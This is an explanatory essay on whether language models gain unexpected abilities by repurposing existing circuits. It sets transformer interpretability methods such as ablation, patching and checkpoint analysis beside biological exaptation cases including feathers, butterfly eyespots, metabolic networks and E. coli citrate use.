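# Repurposing of existing circuits as a source of unanticipated capabilities in neural networks

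## What does it mean for a neural network to repurpose a circuit?

Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B can usually work out which month falls six months after August. It adds six to eight, gets fourteen and converts fourteen into February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that the model computes this sum with the same neurons it uses for ordinary addition.

Neural networks sometimes acquire abilities that nobody trained them for or predicted. One explanation is that parts formed for one use come to serve another, as feathers came to serve flight. Biologists call such a trait an exaptation. The rival explanation is that training builds new parts. How often each explanation is right affects how well people can anticipate new abilities. If these abilities mostly come from existing parts, someone who knows a model's parts can predict something about what it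 may do next. That knowledge is much less useful if most new abilities require new parts.

Researchers use "repurposing" loosely, however, and the calendar case may not be an example of it. Explaining why requires a rough picture of the parts.

### The parts of a language model

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and use stochastic gradient descent to repeatedly adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. The result is a base model. Post-training adjusts the weights further, either on demonstrations of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or by rewarding outputs that score well (reinforcement learning).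 Some developers save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, which provide a partial record of how the network developed.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in its long survey of research on model internals. For each token in the text, a transformer keeps a vector, or long list of numbers, called the residual stream. It starts as a code for the token, and each layer modifies it in turn. Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. Attention heads move information between positions, so that the last word of a sentence can draw on the third. The MLP block works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds its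 own fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

Heads and MLP blocks add to the stream and do not overwrite it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the stream after layer L is

h(L) = h(0) + [A(1) + M(1)] + [A(2) + M(2)] + … + [A(L) + M(L)]

where h(0) is the token's starting vector and A(k) and M(k) are the contributions of the attention heads and the MLP block in layer k. The sum is what makes a transformer open to dissection. Researchers can ask what one term contributed, and a part in an early layer can affect any later layer directly.

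The stream is a vector, and many concepts, though not all, seem to correspond to a direction in its space. The further the stream points in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. For example, one can find a direction associated with refusal by averaging the stream over prompts that a model refuses to answer and subtracting the average over similar prompts that it answers. Adding a positive multiple of this direction to the stream while the model runs makes refusals more likely. A vector used this way is called a steering vector.

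A model appears to represent far more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, it does this by using directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, so a single neuron takes part in several unrelated features. Barez and colleagues treat this hypothesis as unproven for large models, but neurons that respond to several unrelated things are common whatever the cause. They make repurposing harder to identify, since two tasks may share a neuron only because there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

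A circuit is a small set of connected components that causes a particular behaviour. A component is a part that researchers can study alone, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron or a direction. The best-known example of a circuit continues a repeated pattern, so that given A B C A B, the model predicts C. One head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position holding C also contains information about the first B. At the second B, a later head, called an induction head, uses this information to attend to the position of C and raises the probability of C as the next token.

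### Testing what a part does

The simplest test is ablation, in which researchers switch a component off by setting its output to zero or to an average value, and see what the model can no longer do. Patching is more delicate. Researchers run the model on A B C A B and again on A B D A B, then repeat the first run with one head's activation (its output) taken from the second. If the prediction moves from C towards D, that head carries the information about which token to copy.

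Both tests can mislead. Ablating the component that normally produces an answer may have little effect, because a transformer often has several pathways to the same answer and another can compensate. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour. Ablation can also exaggerate a component's role in a particular task, because some components are necessary for almost anything the model does. A large drop in performance is stronger evidence if ablating random components of the same size causes only a small drop, and if the original ablation leaves unrelated tasks intact. Steering can mislead because a vector can produce a behaviour through a route that the model does not ordinarily use.

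### Three conditions for repurposing

A network has repurposed a component for some new behaviour when three things hold:

1. The component had an earlier use.
2. The same component now serves another use.
3. The new behaviour depends on it.

"Use" here means the task that the component helps with, which can change while the operation it performs stays the same. For example, neurons that add numbers still add them when the numbers stand for months.

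Ablation can test these conditions. Let D(A, t) be the accuracy the model loses on task A when a given component is ablated at checkpoint t. Suppose the model acquires ability B between an early checkpoint and the final one. If the component was repurposed for B, D(A, early) should be well above zero, which shows the earlier use, and so should D(B, final). D(A, final) may be large or small, since the component may keep its old function or lose it.

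Ablation at the end of training can show that D(A, final) and D(B, final) are both large, which means that one component serves two tasks. This shared use meets the second and third conditions, but it doesn't establish the first, because it doesn't show which use came first, or whether either did. Feucht and colleagues established shared use for the calendar neurons. A study of the finished model cannot show whether Llama learned sums before it learned to count months, though it may have.

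The literature often doesn't distinguish reuse from repurposing. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found that two tasks in the finished model GPT-2 Medium share about 78 per cent of their most important attention heads, and it calls these shared components both "reused" and "repurposed". By the definition above, the evidence supports only "reused". Even reuse doesn't necessarily mean that two tasks run the same algorithm. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) points out that they may share a component merely because every task needs it.

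Showing that a circuit had one use before another requires checkpoints saved during training. In *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra argued that explanations drawn only from a finished model resemble just-so stories. A structure may be left over from an earlier stage of training, like the human tailbone, and look important only because it is easy to find. She recommended running the same analysis on several checkpoints, which takes little extra work. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) did this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* and found that many of the attention heads that encode the task illustrated by a few examples in a prompt had started as induction heads earlier in training.

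The word "same" in the second condition is also harder to apply to directions than to heads or neurons. A head or neuron has a fixed location in the network, so researchers can find it again at a later checkpoint. Directions have no such location and drift during training, and Barez and colleagues warn that a feature found at one checkpoint does not automatically have a counterpart at the next. Anyone who claims that a network repurposed a direction must therefore also show that the directions found at the earlier and later checkpoints are the same.

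### Four routes to a new ability

A model can gain an ability by repurposing a single component, as with the attention heads that Yin and Steinhardt studied. The evidence for repurposing is that the component was already doing identifiable work before the ability appeared, and that the ability fails without it.

A model may instead combine several skills it already has. Li and Subramani cite work by Mondorf and colleagues in which circuits for simple string edits could be composed to represent more complex edits. This shows that such combination is possible, but not that it happens in ordinary training. Evidence that it had happened would be that the model could perform each step on its own before it could perform the whole task, that the steps still run in their old circuits, and that the last thing to develop was a connection carrying the output of one step to the next. Giving the intermediate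 result to an earlier checkpoint that failed the whole task should then allow it to succeed. The distinction between combining skills and repurposing a circuit is not sharp. The calendar answer requires a sum and then a conversion of fourteen into February, which could be described as a new use of an old circuit or as two skills in sequence.

Sometimes a model already has the complete ability but rarely shows it, and training or a better prompt makes it reliable. Barez and colleagues give a likely example, in which researchers fine-tune one model to describe another's activations in words. This usually works better when they start from a copy of the model under study, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability. A more direct test is to sample the model many times before it gets the extra training. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one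 of k independent attempts succeeds, known as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt will probably seem to lack the ability if tested once, but its pass@100 is about 63 per cent.

A high pass@k proves nothing without a baseline, though. A program that guesses months at random will name the right one at least once in twelve attempts about 65 per cent of the time. The test is informative when a lucky guess is very unlikely, as with a long proof or a working program, or when the earlier model clearly beats chance.

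The remaining route is new construction, in which training builds a component that did not exist before. The architecture fixes the number of heads and neurons before training starts, so in their case training builds a new function from weights that had none. The clearest example is grokking. Researchers trained a small network on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. The network soon memorised the examples it had seen but stayed near chance on the rest. Long afterwards, its accuracy on unseen examples rose sharply. Later analysis of such networks, which Barez and colleagues summarise, found that a general-purpose circuit for the task had been growing gradually while accuracy on unseen examples seemed stuck, and that the parts responsible for memorising then disappeared. The network had only one task, so the circuit could not have been repurposed from another.

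In a large language model, it is much harder to conclude that a component is new rather than repurposed, because nobody can test for every earlier use it might have had. A researcher who tests fifty tasks and finds no earlier use can reasonably suspect that the component is new, but it may have served a task that wasn't tested. The case is stronger if the component's effect grows in step with the new ability and if ablating it at earlier checkpoints changes almost nothing, including the model's general skill at predicting text.

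A single ability can also combine reused and new circuits. When Llama does arithmetic with months, the neurons that add the numbers may be reused, while the mechanism that converts fourteen to February may be new, because ordinary addition doesn't need it.

### Two senses of "unanticipated"

People call a capability unanticipated when developers did not train the model for it, and also when they did not predict it. A capability can meet one of these conditions without the other. Grokking was not predicted. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a researcher discovered it after going on holiday, leaving the network running and returning to find that its accuracy had jumped. But the accuracy was on modular addition, which the network was being trained to do. Conversely, a company that trains a base model on a large amount of text in many languages may confidently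 expect it to translate, without ever giving it translation exercises.

Each sense has its own measurement problem. Whether an ability was predicted depends on who was predicting and what they measured. A score that counts only perfect answers can jump while the probability the model gives to the right answer rises smoothly, so a forecaster who tracked that probability would have been less surprised. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some reported jumps but not all, since some also appear in continuous measures and inside the network. Whether a base model was trained for an ability depends partly on what "trained for" means. Developers may never have thought about calendar puzzles, but internet text contains plenty of dates, and training a model to predict that text rewards getting them right.

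### Why "original function" is hard to pin down

The requirement of an earlier use is vague in the same way. Pretraining has one objective, so on the broadest description, every useful part of a base model has only ever had the function of improving next-token prediction, and no network repurposes anything during pretraining. On the narrowest description, repurposing happens constantly, because an induction head that has so far copied only surnames acquires a new use the first time it copies a chemical formula. Neither description helps much. To make a useful claim, researchers have to define where one task ends and the next begins, preferably before seeing the results.

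It can also be hard to tell which use of a component came first. An animal lineage can have feathers long before it flies, but pretraining text mixes sums, dates, recipes and court judgments from the start, so two uses of a component may develop together, with neither of them original. Models generally learn the simple statistics of neighbouring tokens before more complex structure, so it may be possible to find an earlier use, but each case needs its own evidence. Post-training offers a clearer boundary, because the base model shows what the network was like before it began.

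The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that a new use changes a thing's function only if the thing is also designed further for that use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but after children took to it, its makers added colours and moulds and refined it as a toy, which changed its function. WD-40's makers designed it to displace water and have hardly altered the formula since, so on this view it remains a water displacer, even though people use it as a lubricant. The philosophers conclude that a language model that has been through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning is more than a next-token predictor.

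Their argument concerns whole models, but it also applies to components. If training adjusts a head's weights for a second task, the head is like Play-Doh. If an unusual prompt puts a head to a new use without changing its weights, the head is like WD-40. Both cases meet the three conditions, which concern only use, something ablation can measure, and leave open whether a new use amounts to a new function. The distinction still matters for forecasting, because the adjusted head needed more training before it could serve the second task, while the unchanged head needed only the prompt.

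## How do new traits arise from old parts in evolution?

Biologists have argued about the original functions of parts since Charles Darwin's time. Natural selection preserves a structure only if it already helps, so the early stages of a complex organ are hard to explain. The zoologist St George Mivart raised this objection about wings, since 5 per cent of a wing provides no lift. Darwin answered that the early stages may have helped with something else, and he expanded this answer in the last edition of *On the Origin of Species* (1872). For example, he thought the swim bladder, which keeps a fish afloat, had become the lung. Biologists now think the lungs of early fish became the swim bladder instead.

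Darwin also saw that a feature can be useful without selection having favoured it for that use. A human baby's skull bones have not yet fused, which helps the head through the birth canal. But young birds and reptiles have the same gaps in their skulls even though they hatch from eggs, so the gaps probably did not evolve to ease birth.

Later biologists used the term "preadaptation" for a structure that turned out to suit a new use. Many eventually dropped the term because it suggests that feathers, for example, evolved in preparation for flight, and natural selection cannot prepare a structure for a future use.

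### Spandrels and exaptations

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) attacked their colleagues' habit of breaking an organism into separate traits and proposing an adaptive story for each. When a trait looked less than optimal, these colleagues explained it as a trade-off with some other adaptation, so they attributed even imperfection to selection. Gould and Lewontin wanted biologists to pay more attention to by-products. Their example was the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left where round arches meet beneath a dome. The mosaics fit these spaces so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them, but a dome on arches leaves the spaces anyway. Gould later explained in *The Pattern of Life's History* that they were disputing the view that selection accounts for everything in an organism's form,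 not natural selection itself.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that there are other ways to support a dome, and that the builders of St Mark's chose this one because it gave them surfaces to decorate. He may be right about Venice, but the biological claim doesn't depend on it. Snails are a better example. A shell that coils around an axis can leave a hollow down the middle, and some species brood their eggs in it.

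Three years later, Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba (1982) pointed out in *Exaptation* that biologists used "adaptation" both for features that selection had built for their present role and for features that help now, however they arose. They kept "adaptation" for the first kind and proposed the word "exaptations" for the other useful features. These include co-opted adaptations, which selection built for some other role, and co-opted by-products like the snail's hollow, which selection did not build for any role.

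Feathers are the usual example of an exaptation, a trait co-opted for a new use. The earliest ones belonged to dinosaurs that could not fly, as Live Science's explainer *Exaptation* notes, so they must have had some other use, probably insulation or display. Feathers became an exaptation for flight when they first helped an animal to glide, and selection then adapted them further. For example, a modern flight feather has a narrower vane on its leading edge than on its trailing edge, which matters for flight but not for warmth.

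Evolution also reuses old parts at the scale of molecules, as with crystallins, the proteins in the lens of the eye. A lens needs a high concentration of stable, transparent protein to bend light. In the 1980s molecular biologists discovered that several crystallins are ordinary enzymes. One of the main crystallins in a duck's lens is lactate dehydrogenase, which cells throughout the body use in metabolism. A single gene encodes the enzyme for both uses, and lens cells make far more of it than metabolism requires.

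In chickens, the gene for another enzyme, argininosuccinate lyase, has duplicated. One copy still makes a working enzyme, while the other makes a lens protein that has lost its enzyme activity. When a single gene serves both uses, a mutation that improves the lens may harm metabolism, and a second copy removes that conflict.

### How a gene network gets a second use

Using an existing protein in the lens requires only one gene to become active in a new place, but building a leg requires many genes to switch on in the right cells at the right times. Each gene has regulatory elements, which are short stretches of DNA, usually nearby, where proteins called transcription factors bind and turn the gene on or off. Genes also encode the transcription factors, so genes regulate one another in networks.

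*Wings, Horns, and Butterfly Eyespots* (Monteiro and Podlaha, 2009) explains co-option with a network of three genes. Gene X is active in the tip of a developing leg. Its protein binds to a regulatory element of gene Y and turns Y on, and Y's protein does the same to gene Z. Suppose a mutation gives X another regulatory element, which responds to a factor present at one spot on the wing. X then turns on at that spot, and so do Y and Z, because the connections between the genes already exist. Building the same network from scratch would require a separate mutation for each gene, and each mutation would have to help the animal or spread by luck.

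The shortcut works only if the network is modular, meaning that Y responds to X and Z responds to Y without either also needing signals found only in legs. Some real networks meet this requirement. When researchers switched on the fruit fly gene *eyeless* in tissue that would normally become wings, legs or antennae, clusters of eye units grew there.

A gene network that becomes active in a new tissue is unlikely to work well there at first. Some of its genes may stay off because the tissue lacks a protein they need, and others may turn on but do nothing useful. Over many generations, the network can gain new target genes in that tissue and lose the ones that contribute nothing. Regulatory elements may also duplicate, and selection can then tune one copy for each tissue.

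Co-option can start below the top of a gene network. *Conservation and co-option in developmental programmes* (Sanetra, Begemann et al., 2005) describes a fruit fly with a dark spot at the tip of each wing. Its pigment gene *yellow* gained binding sites for transcription factors that were already present in the wing, so those factors acquired a new target without changing where they were expressed.

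### Telling co-option from a network built anew

If the same genes are active in two structures, evolution may have reused one network or linked the same genes together twice. Similar genes help build insect and vertebrate eyes, but Monteiro and Podlaha conclude that the two lineages recruited them separately, because some are different members of the same gene family and they regulate one another differently.

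Their test for co-option uses the genes in the middle of the network, Y and Z in the example. If the network was co-opted when X switched on in a new place, the existing regulatory elements of Y and Z should work in both places. If the network instead evolved separately in the second place, Y and Z should each have a second element for that place. Researchers can attach an element to a reporter gene, whose product is visible under a microscope, to see where in the animal the element is active. They can also damage the element and see which structures develop abnormally.

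A positive result can mislead, because a stretch of DNA that works in two places may contain two elements side by side, which only finer dissection can separate. The evidence also fades over time, because elements that duplicate and specialise after a co-option come to look like elements that evolved separately. Monteiro and Podlaha therefore expect the test to work best on traits that evolved recently.

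Crystallins allow a version of the test that compares species. Sea squirts, which are relatives of vertebrates, have no lens but do have a gene from one of the crystallin families. In a 2005 study cited by Monteiro and Podlaha, Sebastian Shimeld and colleagues attached this gene's regulatory DNA to a reporter gene and put it into frog tadpoles. The reporter was active in the tadpoles' eyes, including the lens, which suggests that the regulatory connection is older than the lens.

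### Butterfly eyespots

Eyespots are concentric rings of colour on the wings of many butterflies, where they can deter predators or attract mates. Oliver, Tong and colleagues (2012), in *A Single Origin for Nymphalid Butterfly Eyespots Followed by Widespread Loss*, mapped eyespots onto a family tree of 399 species from the largest butterfly family, the nymphalids. In the best-fitting history, eyespots arose once in the family, about 90 million years ago. The researchers also checked five genes in 23 species and found that at least three had become active in eyespot centres around the time eyespots appeared.

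A simultaneous arrival suggests that the genes were already connected. Several lineages later lost the activity of some of these genes but kept their eyespots, which would make sense if a co-opted network had brought along genes that eyespots never needed. However, *Evolutionary history of the recruitment of conserved developmental genes*, a separate comparison of butterfly species, found so much variation that the genes could equally have been recruited one at a time.

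Biologists also disagreed about which network eyespots evolved from, and had proposed those that build legs, divide the embryo into segments, form the wing margin and heal wounds. Wound healing was a serious candidate because an injury to a pupa's wing can produce a ring of colour around the damage. Özsu and Monteiro (2017), in *Wound healing, calcium signaling, and other novel pathways*, found 186 genes whose activity differed between wing tissue with and without eyespots. Of the 114 they could identify, 18 have known roles in wound healing and only three in limb development.

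Five years later, another study involving Monteiro pointed to the appendages instead. In *Butterfly eyespots evolved via cooption of an ancestral gene-regulatory network*, Murugesan, Connahs and colleagues (2022) measured gene activity in the eyespots of the butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* and in other tissues, including legs, wing margins and a wounded wing. Eyespots grouped most closely with antennae, but this result is only suggestive because another statistical method placed them nearer to whole wings.

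The stronger evidence came from regulatory elements. The researchers used CRISPR gene editing to damage a 319-letter stretch of DNA that regulates *Distal-less*, a gene that both limbs and eyespots need. Some of the resulting butterflies lacked eyespots, some lacked legs or a hindwing, and some had stunted antennae. Damage to a regulatory element of a second gene, *spalt*, had similarly wide effects. They then attached a longer piece of DNA containing the *Distal-less* element to a gene for a fluorescent protein. The antennae, mouthparts and legs glowed in embryos, and the eyespot centres glowed later in development. The same DNA was active in the antennae and legs of fruit flies, so the element probably predates the split between flies and butterflies, which happened long before eyespots existed.

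Monteiro and Podlaha's test predicts this for a co-opted network, and the order of events is clear because insects had legs and antennae long before any butterfly had eyespots. The 319 letters could still contain separate binding sites for each structure. Monteiro and Podlaha had considered this unlikely, because a new set of sites would have to evolve on top of an existing element when plenty of other DNA is available.

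It is still unclear how much of the appendage network eyespots use. Murugesan and colleagues found hundreds of genes with similar activity in eyespots and antennae, and hundreds more with different activity. *Antennapedia*, a gene that *Bicyclus* eyespots need, seems to have joined the network later, and its connections to *Distal-less* and *spalt* differ from those in a fly's leg. The eyespot network therefore combines an old core with newer connections.

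The coloured rings of butterfly eyespots may come from a second co-option. In a fly's wing, a signalling protein spreads out from a central stripe. Cells near the stripe activate *spalt* and cells further away activate *Optix*, and a vein forms at the boundary between them. *Spalt* keeps the boundary sharp by repressing *Optix*. In *Shared regulatory networks link vein positioning and eyespot ring formation in butterflies*, Banerjee and Monteiro (2025) found the same arrangement in eyespots, with *spalt* active in the black disc and *Optix* in the orange ring around it. When they disabled *spalt*, *Optix* protein appeared in the disc and orange scales grew there. When they disabled *Optix*, the orange scales turned brown and *spalt* stayed where it was.

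The evidence for repurposing is weaker for the rings than for the centres. Banerjee and Monteiro showed that the genes interact in the same way in the rings and the veins, but not that they use the same regulatory elements in both. The researchers have also yet to test whether the ring genes respond to the signal from the eyespot's centre. Disabling *Optix* had no visible effect on the veins of *Bicyclus*. The resemblance is partly to the veins of flies, which may form by a different mechanism from the butterfly's.

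Once eyespots had evolved, they were themselves co-opted to new places on the wings. *Nymphalid eyespots are co-opted to novel wing locations following a similar pattern* (Schachat, Oliver and Monteiro, 2015) reports that eyespots began in a few sectors on the underside of the hindwing and later appeared in other sectors, on the forewing and on the upper surfaces.

### Was every adaptation once an exaptation?

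In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett made a more general objection to Gould and Vrba's term "exaptation". He argued that any adaptation, traced back far enough, came from a structure that did something else or nothing at all, so every adaptation is an exaptation and the term doesn't pick out a separate group. *Why exaptation is an unnecessary term in the science of form* (2015), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, makes a similar objection using the example of penguins. The earliest known penguins already swam and could not fly, but their wings were less modified for swimming than those of later penguins. On the blog's account, this is ordinary adaptation of an existing structure, and a change of function doesn't call for a new word.

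This objection to sorting whole traits into two categories seems right. It is weaker when the question concerns a particular role and starting date. For example, biologists can ask what already existed when feathers first helped an animal to glide, and what selection added afterwards. The answer differs from trait to trait, even if every trait has some co-option in its past. The genetic test also still works, because whether the connections between *Distal-less* and *spalt* are older than eyespots doesn't depend on whether legs were themselves co-opted from something earlier.

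A more practical difficulty is establishing what a feature originally did, as Darwin's mistake about the lung suggests. Humans are the only species with a chin, and nobody knows what it is for. Some researchers have proposed that it is a by-product, while others argue from how fast it evolved that selection favoured it. How well a feature suits its present function doesn't settle such questions, because selection may have improved the fit after the feature was co-opted. Gould accepted only historical evidence, either the order in which features appear in the fossil record or an order inferred by comparing living relatives.

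### Novelty without co-option

Sometimes a part survives while almost everything connected to it changes. Nocedal, Mancera and Johnson (2017), in *Gene regulatory network plasticity predates a switch in function*, studied Ndt80, a transcription factor that controls spore formation in most of the fungi they considered. In *Candida albicans*, a yeast that infects humans, it instead helps control biofilms, the layers of cells that coat surfaces such as medical implants. Fewer than 13 per cent of the genes it regulates in *Candida* are also its targets in baker's yeast. Its targets had also been changing in other lineages, including those where it still controls spore formation. Evolution did not carry Ndt80's network over intact, whereas it seems to have done so with at least part of the appendage network in eyespots.

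Geneticists have found genes that arose from DNA that previously coded for no protein. In 1977, before these discoveries, the biologist François Jacob judged the chance of a useful protein arising from scratch to be practically zero, and thought that evolution worked by tinkering with existing genes. The gene for the protein that stops ice crystals from growing in the blood of some northern cod came from non-coding DNA. Antarctic fish have a nearly identical antifreeze protein, but their gene arose partly from the gene for a digestive enzyme.

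The cell copies and translates the cod's new gene and exports its protein with the machinery it already uses for other genes. But if relying on that machinery counted as co-option, every possible new gene would be a case of it. Anyone estimating how often evolution reuses old parts therefore has to specify whether they are counting genes, their regulatory connections or whole networks.

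## How often do old parts gain new uses, and does the pattern carry over to neural networks?

Biologists chose to study feathers and eyespots because they are striking, so these examples show that co-option happens but not how often. Estimating a rate requires taking a large set of parts, listing their possible uses, and checking them all. Biologists have come closest to doing this with metabolism, the network of chemical reactions that turns food into the materials of a cell.

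### Metabolic networks with untested abilities

*A latent capacity for evolutionary innovation through exaptation in metabolic systems* (Barve and Wagner, 2013) tested whether a metabolic network required to sustain life on one food could also sustain it on others. The study drew on a catalogue of 5,906 known reactions, of which any one organism uses only a fraction. Starting with the 1,397 reactions of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, a computer program repeatedly added a random reaction from the catalogue and then deleted a random one, rejecting any deletion that left the network unable to sustain life on glucose. After 5,000 swaps, the network no longer resembled that of *E. coli*. The program saved a copy and continued swapping reactions and saving copies until it had 500 networks.

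A network could live on glucose if it could make 63 essential molecules with glucose as its only source of carbon. The researchers tested this with a method called flux balance analysis. Let S be a table of how much of each substance each reaction produces or uses up, and let v be the list of reaction rates. In a steadily growing cell nothing piles up or runs out, so

Sv = 0

The program looks for the rates that satisfy this equation and produce the most biomass. If the maximum biomass is zero, the network cannot sustain life on that food.

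Of the 500 glucose networks, 96 per cent could also live on at least one of 49 other foods, and the average network could live on 4.86 of them. The researchers then repeated the test with each of the other foods as the required one. Networks that had to live on acetate could use 9.75 others on average, compared with 0.27 for adenosine. Larger networks tended to be able to use more extra foods, with a rank correlation of 0.6 across seven network sizes from 400 to 1,600 reactions. The number also varied more among large networks than among small ones.

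Wagner's statement to the Santa Fe Institute that "exaptations exceed adaptations several-fold" goes too far, because the study compared one required ability with several potential ones, and a potential ability becomes an exaptation only if the organism meets the food and benefits from it. The ratio also depends on how many foods the researchers test. Their model assumed that a cell can take in every food and ignored whether the necessary genes are switched on, so some of the latent abilities might not work in a real cell. On the other hand, many reactions in the sampled networks were disconnected from the rest and could do nothing. When Barve and Wagner removed such reactions from the catalogue, the average for glucose rose from 4.86 to 10.5. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to find a version of the model in which latent abilities are rare.

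Predicting which abilities a network has is much harder. On average, two glucose networks shared only 32 per cent of the extra foods that either could use, and almost a quarter of pairs shared none. Even a close chemical relationship between two foods did not reliably predict that a network could use both. A single reaction turns glucose into glucose-6-phosphate, yet 23 per cent of the glucose networks could not live on glucose-6-phosphate because they processed glucose by another route. Of the networks that had to live on acetate, 90 per cent could also live on the amino acid serine, but only 6 per cent could live on N-acetylneuraminate, although both are two reactions away from acetate. The broad chemical family was a better predictor. Serine and acetate enter metabolism in the same region, while N-acetylneuraminate enters with the sugars.

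The average is also less impressive as a basis for forecasting. If glucose networks can use an average of 4.86 of 49 other foods, the chance that one can use any particular food is about one in ten, without considering the chemistry. A forecaster would nearly always be right that a glucose network has some unselected ability, but would usually be wrong about which one if they picked at random.

### Bacteria that lack a gene

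When the study came out, Quanta Magazine's *Evolution as Opportunist* noted that Barve and Wagner still had to confirm the result in living organisms. Wayne Patrick and colleagues had already run a related experiment on living bacteria in 2007. They took 104 strains of *E. coli*, each missing a gene it needed to grow on a simple glucose medium, and made the cells overproduce the proteins of other *E. coli* genes. In about a fifth of the strains, at least one of these other genes restored growth.

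In that experiment the researchers supplied the extra protein. Lindahl, Berruga-Fernández and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolutionary Maintenance of Amino Acid Prototrophy in Escherichia coli*, tested whether ordinary mutations could rescue bacteria in the same way. They used 59 strains, each missing a gene needed to make an amino acid. They spread up to about a billion cells on each plate and waited five days for colonies, but only ten strains recovered.

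One of the ten lacked SerB, the enzyme for the last step in making serine. The rescued cells all had mutations expected to increase production of the enzymes that make histidine, another amino acid. Some had about thirty copies of the relevant stretch of DNA, and others had changes in the DNA that controls it. One of these enzymes, HisB, normally acts on a molecule similar in structure to the one SerB acts on. Lindahl and colleagues think that HisB can do SerB's job weakly and that a large excess of it makes enough serine for growth. When they also deleted the gene for HisB, they found no rescued cells. This satisfies all three conditions for repurposing, because HisB had an earlier use, it gained another, and the recovery depended on it.

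Not every rescue was of this kind. In three of the ten strains, the missing gene normally controls other genes, and the mutations seem only to have turned those genes back on in their original roles. In the strain without the enzyme ProB, by contrast, single changes to a different enzyme probably made it release an intermediate that ProB would have produced.

The two experiments also give some idea of how predictable a rescue is. Together they rescued 15 of the amino acid strains, 11 of which Patrick's group had rescued. Six strains recovered in both studies, five of them through the same gene, but each study also rescued strains that the other missed. Most of the rescued bacteria grew poorly, and in the first day their numbers typically increased at least ten times less than those of normal bacteria.

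Researchers can predict new uses better when they know the side reactions of an organism's enzymes. The review *Enzyme promiscuity in the field of synthetic biology applied to white biotechnology* describes how Guzman and colleagues used a computer model to predict unusual foods that *E. coli* might come to use through such reactions. They then evolved the bacteria in the laboratory, and the bacteria became able to grow on several of the predicted foods, including the sugar D-lyxose. But this method requires a list of each enzyme's weak side reactions as well as its normal ones, and nobody has an equivalent list for a language model.

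### Simple functions as stepping stones

HisB needed only to be present in larger amounts to take on its new function. More complex abilities need several parts to work together, and an incomplete set may be useless. Richard Lenski and colleagues studied this problem in 2003 using digital organisms, computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. The original program could only copy itself. The researchers gave extra processing time to programs that could perform any of nine logic functions, with the largest reward for the hardest, which compares two strings of ones and zeros and marks every place where they match.

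Programs evolved the hardest function in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded eight simpler functions, and in none of 50 when they rewarded only the hardest. The first programs to perform it differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but the function also depended on many earlier mutations. An observer who saw only parent and offspring would have thought that the ability had no precursors.

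The simpler functions mattered as a group, but no particular one was essential. Populations reached the hardest function by different routes, some of which included mutations that were harmful when they first appeared. An observer could not have relied on a fixed list of simpler functions to anticipate the hardest one.

*Adaptive evolution of complex innovations through stepwise metabolic niche expansion* found a similar pattern in a model of metabolism. It examined 538 pairs of reactions that benefit an organism in some new environment only when it has both. In 40 per cent of the pairs, one of the two reactions was enough for growth in some other environment, so an organism could evolve that reaction first for its benefit there and gain the second later. In the remaining 60 per cent, neither reaction alone enabled growth in any of the 321 environments tested, so the pair could not evolve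 in this way.

### How *E. coli* came to eat citrate

In 1988 Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a common ancestor and gave them a small amount of glucose each day. Their medium also contained citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. It has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but it uses this gene only without oxygen. After more than 30,000 generations, one of the twelve populations became the first to grow on the citrate.

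The laboratory had frozen samples throughout, so Zachary Blount and colleagues could restart evolution from different points in that population's history. Citrate use evolved again only from later samples and never from the original ancestor. If it had depended on just one very rare mutation, every starting point should have had roughly the same small chance of success. Earlier mutations had made citrate use more likely to evolve, although the population still could not use citrate. Blount's group calls this stage potentiation.

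The ability appeared in the next stage, actualization. A duplication of a stretch of DNA containing the transporter gene placed the new copy under the control of a promoter, a switch for a gene, that is active when oxygen is present. The existing protein still moved citrate into the cell, but the cell now made it when oxygen was present.

The first citrate users gained little from their new food, but later mutations refined the trait, making their descendants much better at using citrate. Blount (2020) argues that a new trait's long-term survival depends partly on its "refinement potential", the capacity for inherited changes that improve the trait and fit it into the rest of the organism's life.

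A biologist studying the ancestor's genes in 1988 could have noticed the transporter and listed citrate use as a possibility. They could not have predicted from the genes alone that the ability would take more than 30,000 generations to evolve, or which of the twelve identical populations would evolve it. A more specific prediction would have required knowing which mutations made the ability easier to evolve, and researchers identified the potentiated stage only afterward, by rerunning evolution.

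Current performance can also be a poor guide to later success. In *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population*, Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived four bacteria from another frozen sample of Lenski's experiment. Two belonged to lineages that eventually took over the population, and two to lineages that died out. The eventual winners were less fit at the time. The researchers replayed evolution many times from each bacterium and concluded that the winners had greater potential to improve.

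### Reuse in brains and small networks

In *Neural reuse* (2010), the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson argued that brain circuits commonly acquire new uses during normal development as well as evolution, often without losing their old ones. On this view, a circuit may need hardly any internal change to gain a new use, only new connections to other circuits.

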